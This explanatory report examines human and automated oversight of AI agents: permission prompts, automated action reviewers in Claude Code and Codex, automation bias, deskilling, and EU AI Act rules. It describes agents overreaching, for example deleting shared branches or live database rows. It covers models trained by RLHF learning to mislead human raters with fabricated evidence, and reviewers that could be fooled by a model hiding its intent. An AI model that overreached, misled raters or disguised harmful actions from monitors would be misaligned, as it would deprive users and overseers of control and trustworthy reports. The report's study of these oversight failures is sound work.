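Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, whereas the check's detection rate stayed flat. Repetition dulls attention to most kinds of warning, so this is plausible. Some of the fall might instead reflect who got that far, since a tester who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Either way, 5% is very low. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of all prompts in ordinary use, so a dangerous command late in a session seems to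 have stood out only slightly more than a routine one. (The 3% comes from different people doing different work, so the comparison is rough.)

### Would people do better with their own work?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and none of their files were at risk. A developer who recognises the name of the company's customer database has a reason to stop that the testers didn't have. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The 13.6% figure is probably too low for a developer who knows the project well, but this experiment doesn't show by how much.

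People can do better under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

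The group that had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. Much of the overreach they allowed was one fairly harmless action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of 34 people approved. Excluding that call, the group blocked 68% of the overreach, but they still approved deleting the timesheet about a third of the time.

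These people saw only 18 prompts, could understand all of them, and had good reason to refuse more than a third. Yan's result suggests that approval prompts can work reasonably well when they are rare and readable. But a programmer using a coding agent usually sees many more prompts, often in technical language and nearly all of them for safe actions.

However, showing people fewer prompts wasn't enough to improve their choices. For a second group in Yan's study, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to people, including all seven that overreached. People approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

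### Counting false alarms

Anthropic's experiment measured how many dangerous commands the check caught, but not how many harmless ones it blocked, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The best evidence on false alarms is an earlier test in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40 per 10,000. By comparison, users refuse about 300 of every 10,000 prompts, though often for good reasons unrelated to danger. The check's high detection rate therefore doesn't seem to come from blocking everything that looks unusual. But Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so its false alarm rate may have changed.

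The earlier test also included 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user hadn't authorised. The check missed 17% of them. With only 52 cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%, but the higher miss rate makes sense because these cases were less clear-cut. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of the check on requests written to leave the scope or risk unclear. Results on clearly dangerous commands don't carry over to such requests.

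People don't always agree about these cases either. When reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, their agreement was only moderate (kappa 0.52). Anthropic avoided this problem by using obviously dangerous commands, so its experiment provides little evidence about borderline ones.

The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and thinks auto mode is better. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that the check resists malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. That seems reasonable, since Anthropic sells the product and designed the experiment.

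### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how harmful each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

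This supports the experiment only weakly, because both percentages depend on which sessions were flagged. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, and six in each contain serious harm. If the safety systems flag 100 of the manual sessions and 250 of the auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions will be 6% and 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally safe. Anthropic's article doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

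Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the people who used it may have had more that an agent could damage. Session length probably biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because a longer session gives an agent more chances to do harm. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Randomly assigning willing users to a mode and then checking all their sessions would resolve much of this uncertainty.

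### How the automated check decides

Most actions never reach the checking model. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, because these actions change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project, which the user can inspect and reverse later. The model generally checks shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The check assesses what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent tried to delete branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The check is designed to block such a deletion, because the request was vague and the deletion would be hard to undo. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations,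 so that a misleading explanation can't affect the decision.

To save time, it flags any doubtful action in a fast first stage, then reasons through only the flagged actions in a slower second stage. In the earlier test, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

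When the check blocks an action, it sends the reason to the agent, which usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. This may happen late in a long session, when the testers in Anthropic's experiment did worst. But a request that comes after hours without one might get more attention than the fiftieth in a series, though neither Anthropic nor Yan tested this.

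Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on). When it introduced auto mode, it called the feature "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". This advice is consistent with its experiment, which compared the check with people answering a stream of prompts, not with an engineer examining one important change.

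An assistant should ask for help when a review is expected to save more than it costs. If a wrong command would cost $100,000 and a careful review costs $20, the review is worth doing whenever it reduces the chance of that mistake by more than 1 in 5,000. But this assumes that the reviewer examines the change, which is easier to arrange for two reviews a week than for 200 prompts a day.

### How OpenAI's agents ask

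OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on fixed limits. It normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces, where it can edit the project's files but can't reach the network. OpenAI offers three approval policies. Codex can ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never ask. Requests go to the user by default, but the user can have a separate AI agent review them instead.

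Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

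With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The sandbox had already made review unnecessary for 93% of the actions, which is a large part of why there were so few interruptions. The reviewer refused 90.3% of artificial cases of agents going too far, close to the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. But the companies used different cases, so the figures don't show that the two checks are equally good.

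The reviewer in Codex reads more than Anthropic's does, including the agent's visible messages and the results of its earlier actions. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex stops its current work after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and may refuse it again. Requests to control an app on the user's computer go straight to the user.

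Like Anthropic, OpenAI says its reviewer makes mistakes and doesn't guarantee security. Trębacz and colleagues add that the reviewer isn't designed to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary.

Some products limit users' control over which actions need approval. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked the user to approve every action that came under a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to grant approval in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any permission policy for the browser. They concluded that users often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

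### What a single command doesn't show

People correct agents for many reasons besides dangerous commands. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they stepped in while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 54% that it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it had changed more than they had requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A person is more likely to notice the first three faults in a plan or in the finished code than in a single command, and Anthropic's experiment tested neither plan review nor code review. People therefore still have reason to read plans and review results when an automated check replaces the approval prompts.

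Sometimes even a careful reader can't judge a command, because its text doesn't show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't included enough information for them to decide.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files and then rebuilding a program. The command follows instructions stored in a separate file that differs between projects, so it deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A person or an automated reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell which it will delete.

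One method first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project. A reviewing model then receives a short report of what happened, such as which files changed and whether the command tried to use the network. If the model approves, the changes stay, and if it refuses, the system restores the earlier state. Of 682 tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with this method, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode.

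A second set of tasks paired each dangerous command with an identical one whose effects were harmless. The method let harm through in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly blocked 1.0% of the harmless ones. The same report could presumably help human reviewers too, though the experiment didn't include any. But the method only works for actions that a computer can undo. Restoring a folder doesn't reverse an email or a bank transfer, so a person or a program still has to judge those before they happen.

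## Why do human supervisors miss errors?

Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so telling supervisors to be careful probably isn't enough. Supervisors can miss errors because their attention fades, because they have lost the skill to spot them, or because they never had the knowledge to judge the work. The right remedy depends on the cause. A break may help a tired expert, but it won't help someone who can't follow the calculation they're checking.

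### Watching for rare errors

The shop's supervisor may approve correct refunds all afternoon before a wrong one appears. Psychologists call the ability to stay alert for such rare events vigilance. In Norman Mackworth's experiments, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and had to respond when it occasionally took a double step. People in such experiments go on noticing many of the signals, but they notice fewer as time passes. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) slightly overstates this when it cites Mackworth's work as showing that even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Anthropic's testers similarly caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

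Requiring people to act at every step doesn't necessarily keep them alert. A classic way to hold plant operators' attention was to have them log readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Clicking "approve" takes even less thought. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) warns that a user may keep prompting an agent, reviewing its work and approving its actions while paying only superficial attention to the details.

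Rare errors also take more effort to find. Suppose a proper check of one refund takes $1 worth of the supervisor's effort. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the shop spends $20 of effort for each error. If the assistant improves until only 0.1% are wrong, that figure rises to $1,000. A supervisor who approves every refund without checking will then be right 999 times out of 1,000, and the employer will struggle to distinguish them from one who checks. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people consistently checking rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

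### Following the AI's mistakes

Supervisors can also examine an error and still accept it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence.

In one experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They saw a suggested rating beside each image, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

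| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The effect could be smaller in a real clinic, since these readings had no consequences for patients. But real systems make far fewer mistakes, which might make doctors more trusting or less used to looking for errors.

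An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The shop's monitoring program could have the same effect if the supervisor assumes that somebody has already checked any refund it doesn't flag.

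Supervisors miss some errors because people take advice when they are uncertain, and AI assistants give a great deal of it. This has little to do with the advice coming from a machine. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount.

AI's help can far outweigh the errors it causes, even though the cases it gets wrong become harder for people to catch. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%.

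### The hardest moments and the least practice

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. A designer who considers human operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. In practice, these are watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system usually requires more skill than routine manual control, because something has already gone wrong and the usual actions may not work. But an operator who has spent months watching the system has had little practice. Bainbridge argued that because physical skills fade and people are slow to retrieve knowledge they rarely use, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one when taking over. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions,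 while inexperienced operators overshoot and have to correct themselves.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time. A programmer faces the same difficulty when a coding agent stops after two hours to ask a question about its work.

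If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

One irony Bainbridge describes is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant also have skills from running it by hand, which their successors will never acquire in the same way. Some operators seem to have understood this problem. Bainbridge knew of one plant where the staff would switch to manual control at night unless managers were present.

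The comparison with AI assistants is good but imperfect. An operator may have seconds to stabilise a plant, while a programmer can usually stop an agent and spend an hour reading its work. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, as it is for much office work. Her argument applies best where stopping isn't enough, such as during a conversation with an angry customer or halfway through a change to a live database.

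### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A much-discussed test of Bainbridge's prediction comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge doctors partly by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

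In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

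Sánchez calls this an early signal because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients. Once the centres were using AI for some patients, those examined without it may have differed from the patients examined before the change. The season or another change at the centres could also have affected the results. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but they could only adjust for those in the records.

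*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
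| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian study, AI clearly helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither they nor the experienced doctors did significantly better or worse afterwards than before. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a margin of error from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The Polish estimate was a fall of 31%, with a margin of error from 11% to 47%. If the two measures of detection are comparable, the Norwegian result is evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate, but a smaller loss would fit both studies.

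Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI. In an earlier experiment, endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was also checking for polyps, and doctors who alternate between working with and without AI might keep that habit when the AI is off. The Polish result would then reflect a change in attention more than a loss of skill.

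Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, so they had no reason to lose skill. They found no more polyps with it than without it.

The Norwegian trial is also weak evidence about beginners. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all seven had gained experience over the years of the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures among doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists.

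### Programming and writing

Programmers who supervise agents have some of the habits Bainbridge would have predicted. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers became "cognitively distant" from the code, which made even simple faults harder to find and fix. This may happen within a single project, because programmers can be unfamiliar with code they didn't write even if their skills haven't declined.

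Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This doesn't show that they lost skill. A person's brain probably also works differently with a calculator than with pencil and paper, but the difference matters only if they become worse at doing sums without the calculator.

The Norwegian design would suit both fields. Programmers could look for planted faults without AI, work with an agent for several months, then look for similar faults, again without AI. A comparison group that never used the agent would show how much people improve or forget anyway. Separating experienced programmers from beginners would also help, since Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who learn a job with AI may never develop the skills they need to supervise it.

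### Rewarding persuasive wrong answers

Even a rested and practised supervisor can't check work they don't understand, so they tend to rely on features they can see. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. If annotators do this while rating answers for training, the model can learn to produce those features instead of correct answers.

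Suppose a model answers half its questions correctly, and annotators approve 70% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Their overall approval rate is:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 45% = 57.5%

If the model learns to make its wrong answers as convincing as its right ones, approval rises to 70%, though it still gets half the questions wrong. A developer who looks only at approval would think the model had improved.

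Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models by reinforcement learning and asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. In a reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, while the model argued for one of them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), so hardly anyone could have read one in full. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked.

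The table covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward based on general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In the reading task, they learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more believable evidence. In the programming task, faulty programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests than before, so reduced effort doesn't explain the missed errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded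 correct answers instead, the models misled people far less.

These figures are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

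In the forum version of their article, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the critics still accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people and that this has happened in real products. The flattering ChatGPT update is an obvious example. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which models agreed with people more than other humans would, and people preferred and trusted those models. So the mechanism seems real, but Wen and colleagues' numbers aren't a sound estimate of how strong it is.

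### Right answers marked wrong

People who can't check an answer may also reject a correct one. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The trial didn't measure why access to it made so little difference. The doctors may have asked poor questions, or they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

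GPT-4 is an old model, and the problem gets worse as models improve. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics calculations and their solutions from experts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running as an agent with web search, got 49 right. The researchers first thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the human solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

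If a developer had used the original solutions to train a model, the training would have penalised the model for correct physics. These were favourable conditions for human judges, because specialists wrote the problems and every problem had a definite answer.

Chandra and colleagues looked again because the model and the experts disagreed. Checking only disagreements can't reveal errors that both made. Two separate mistakes are unlikely to produce the same long decimal number, but some experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so not all the solutions were fully independent.

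Checking such work is also expensive. The agent's answers cost under $3 each on average, while a typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. If the only way to check an answer is to repeat the calculation, a company that reviews everything loses most of what it saved by using the agent. It could compare several agents' answers and have an expert check only those that disagree, but agents trained on the same literature may make the same mistake.

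### When experts disagree

Many judgements can't be settled the way physicists settle a disagreement, by correcting the calculation, because there is no answer to check against. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such judgement, the choice between two proposals for AI safety research. They needed reliable human labels before they could test how well models make this choice.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each set separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated reliability by comparing a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair.

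| Preferences included | Estimated agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| After discussion, strong confidence only | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, which also had a clear gap in scores | 77% |

Guessing would give about 50% agreement, so the first judgements showed little real agreement. Some researchers disagreed about whether a technique would work, while others had misread a proposal. They may also have been short of time. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that they spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal.

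If one proposal in each pair really is better, the agreement rate gives a rough idea of how often each researcher is right. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and a rate of 53% implies only about 62%. Their real accuracy could be lower, because researchers who share a mistaken belief will agree and still be wrong.

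The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human labels 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. On the assumptions above, even a model with perfect judgement would match them only about 87% of the time, and the test would count its other answers as errors. Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs on which people had clear and confident views, but a supervisor who has to decide on every proposal can't drop the hard ones.

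### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents make all of these problems worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, following the plan and foreseeing harm. The agent produces text and actions faster than the user can read them. The user starts to rely on shortcuts, does less of the work themselves and gradually loses the knowledge needed to notice a mistake.

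The argument goes further than Bainbridge's because the machine can learn from its supervisor. Suppose a company counts approvals as successes and trains its agent on them. A tired user approves plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, so the agent produces more of them. These plans make careful reading seem even less necessary, so the next round of approvals contains even less information. Cursor, for example, already trains its models on whether programmers accept the models' suggestions.

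Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Nor do they expect better explanations to solve the problem, because users often don't read explanations closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

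Much of the strain on supervisors comes from asking them to check routine actions, which developers are already handing to software. OpenAI's sandbox and automated reviewer, for example, spare the user nearly all of these checks. A person who answers a few questions has no reason to develop the habits of someone who answers hundreds. Developers can also weaken the feedback loop by rewarding the assistant for results that a test has confirmed rather than for approvals.

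This reply deals with fatigue better than with skill, because someone who answers only a few questions gets even less practice, and those few are probably the hardest. Mitchell and colleagues' case for lost skill is also weaker than their slogan suggests. It combines evidence from different jobs and technologies, and they ran no new experiment following supervisors of agents over time. The Norwegian trial shows that regular use of AI doesn't have to make people worse at working without it. Mitchell and colleagues' argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about design than as a claim that decline is inevitable.

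Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, reach a similar practical conclusion from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They found that supervisors need to know what an agent can do, see what it is doing, control it and step in early enough to matter. A user can't arrange most of this alone, so Passi and Singh want the companies that build and deploy agents to share the responsibility.

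### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Even the most attentive supervisor can't see some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw one patient at a time, so they couldn't have worked out these rates, which only show up when someone checks many patients' records together.

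A company can measure its supervisors in a similar way with **planted errors**. The shop could occasionally show the supervisor a wrong refund that the software will never pay. If the supervisor catches 40 out of 50, the detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. Planted errors also make attention more worthwhile. In the example where 0.1% of refunds are wrong, planting another 2% cuts the effort per catchable error from $1,000 to about $48.

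Bainbridge warned against raising a machine's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The shop can reduce that risk by revealing each planted error as soon as the supervisor has decided, which probably also helps the supervisor learn. The radiologists followed many wrong suggestions even though 12 in 40 were wrong, so frequent errors alone don't seem to restore vigilance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed errors to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to judge people's performance.

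**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** should prevent the supervisor from starting with the AI's conclusion. In *TASTE*, researchers did something similar by scoring proposals alone before discussing them. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% after they discussed the proposals and removed less confident judgements, so the increase doesn't show how much either step contributed. Mitchell and colleagues note early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. Judging first also takes nearly as much work as having no AI, because the person does the whole task. For most businesses it makes more sense on a random sample or on the few decisions where a mistake would be very expensive.

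**Shorter shifts** are a natural response to the research on vigilance, but each new supervisor needs time to catch up. If a supervisor spends 15 minutes learning what an agent has been doing and then watches for 30, a third of the paid time goes on catching up. Separate refund requests need much less background, so rotating staff every half hour would be easier at the shop than on a long programming project.

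**Practice without AI** was one of Bainbridge's suggestions. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. In the Polish study, doctors did an average of 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after its introduction, and their detection rate still appeared to fall. Unassisted work may not be enough if nobody tells doctors what they missed. Practising on real patients could also leave more adenomas undetected. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of those they examined with AI and 40.4% of those they examined without it. At those rates, about 14 of every 100 patients used for practice would have adenomas that the doctor missed but would have found with AI. Practising on recorded examinations with known answers would avoid this and show doctors what they missed.

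**Training people about AI's mistakes** did not fully protect doctors from bad advice in another trial. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they worked through six cases with a language model's advice available. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received normal advice. The course might still have helped, but the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with.

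**AI critics** point out possible faults for a person to check. The strongest related evidence comes from the Swedish mammography trial and the colonoscopy trials, where AI marked possible signs of disease and doctors found more cancers or adenomas. Those systems examined patients rather than another AI's work, but the same principle should apply. A doctor can inspect a marked spot in seconds. A programmer can check a critic's warning just as easily if it identifies the line of code that deletes the customer table, but a general warning that the change looks risky leaves the programmer to find the fault.

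Wen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that most research on AI help for human judges hadn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where people need the most help. The breast-screening readers also did much worse on cancers that their AI hadn't marked. A company that introduces a critic should therefore plant some errors that the critic misses and check whether its supervisors still find them.

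## What does the law require, and who answers for a failure?

European law relies on human supervisors to control the AI systems it classes as high-risk, even though supervisors miss many errors. The EU's AI Act requires companies to build those systems so that people can supervise them. Data protection and consumer laws sometimes let the person dealing with an assistant demand a human. Neither approach guarantees that the human will notice the mistake or have the power to fix it.

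### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems. The provider must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of the risk of automation bias
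- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it with a button or similar control that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, so a supervisor on the loop can be enough. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities.

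Some agents will need more than a stop button. If an agent has moved half the records in a customer database, halting it may leave the database in a worse state than letting it finish. For the agent to reach a "safe state", its provider would also have to build a way to undo the work.

The AI Act's duty on automation bias requires only awareness of the bias, not resistance to it. The doctors who followed a language model's bad advice did so even though they had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, for example, but the deployer decides how many cases a supervisor gets per hour.

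Deployers have some duties of their own. In 2026 the EU softened the general duty to train staff in AI, but Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still ensure that the people overseeing those systems are competent.

### Which assistants count as high-risk

Outside regulated products, an assistant is high-risk if its provider intends it for one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Handling ordinary refunds isn't a listed use. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services*.

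| What the assistant does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a benefits officer on how the law applies to one applicant | Yes | its answers influence the decision |
| Gives the officer facts such as the applicant's age | No | it does a narrow task, and the officer must review the information |
| Rates the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service | Yes | it affects who gets help first |
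| Helps a customer fill in a credit application | No | it takes no part in assessing the customer |
| Handles complaints about a refused loan | No | it doesn't reassess the customer's credit |

A company can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a supervisor. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a supervisor doesn't change. The draft also treats several linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. The law firm William Fry points out that a single high-risk function makes the whole of a broader system high-risk. If the imaginary shop let its assistant judge which customers could afford to pay in instalments, the entire assistant could come under Article 14.

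The duties for other assistants are lighter. Since 2 August 2026, customer-service chatbots in the EU have had to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*. The rule doesn't cover AI that only helps a staff member who gives the final answer, as in Alibaba's trial, where AI drafted replies for staff.

### The dates, and the systems that may never have to comply

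No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules mainly because technical standards weren't ready and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce them.

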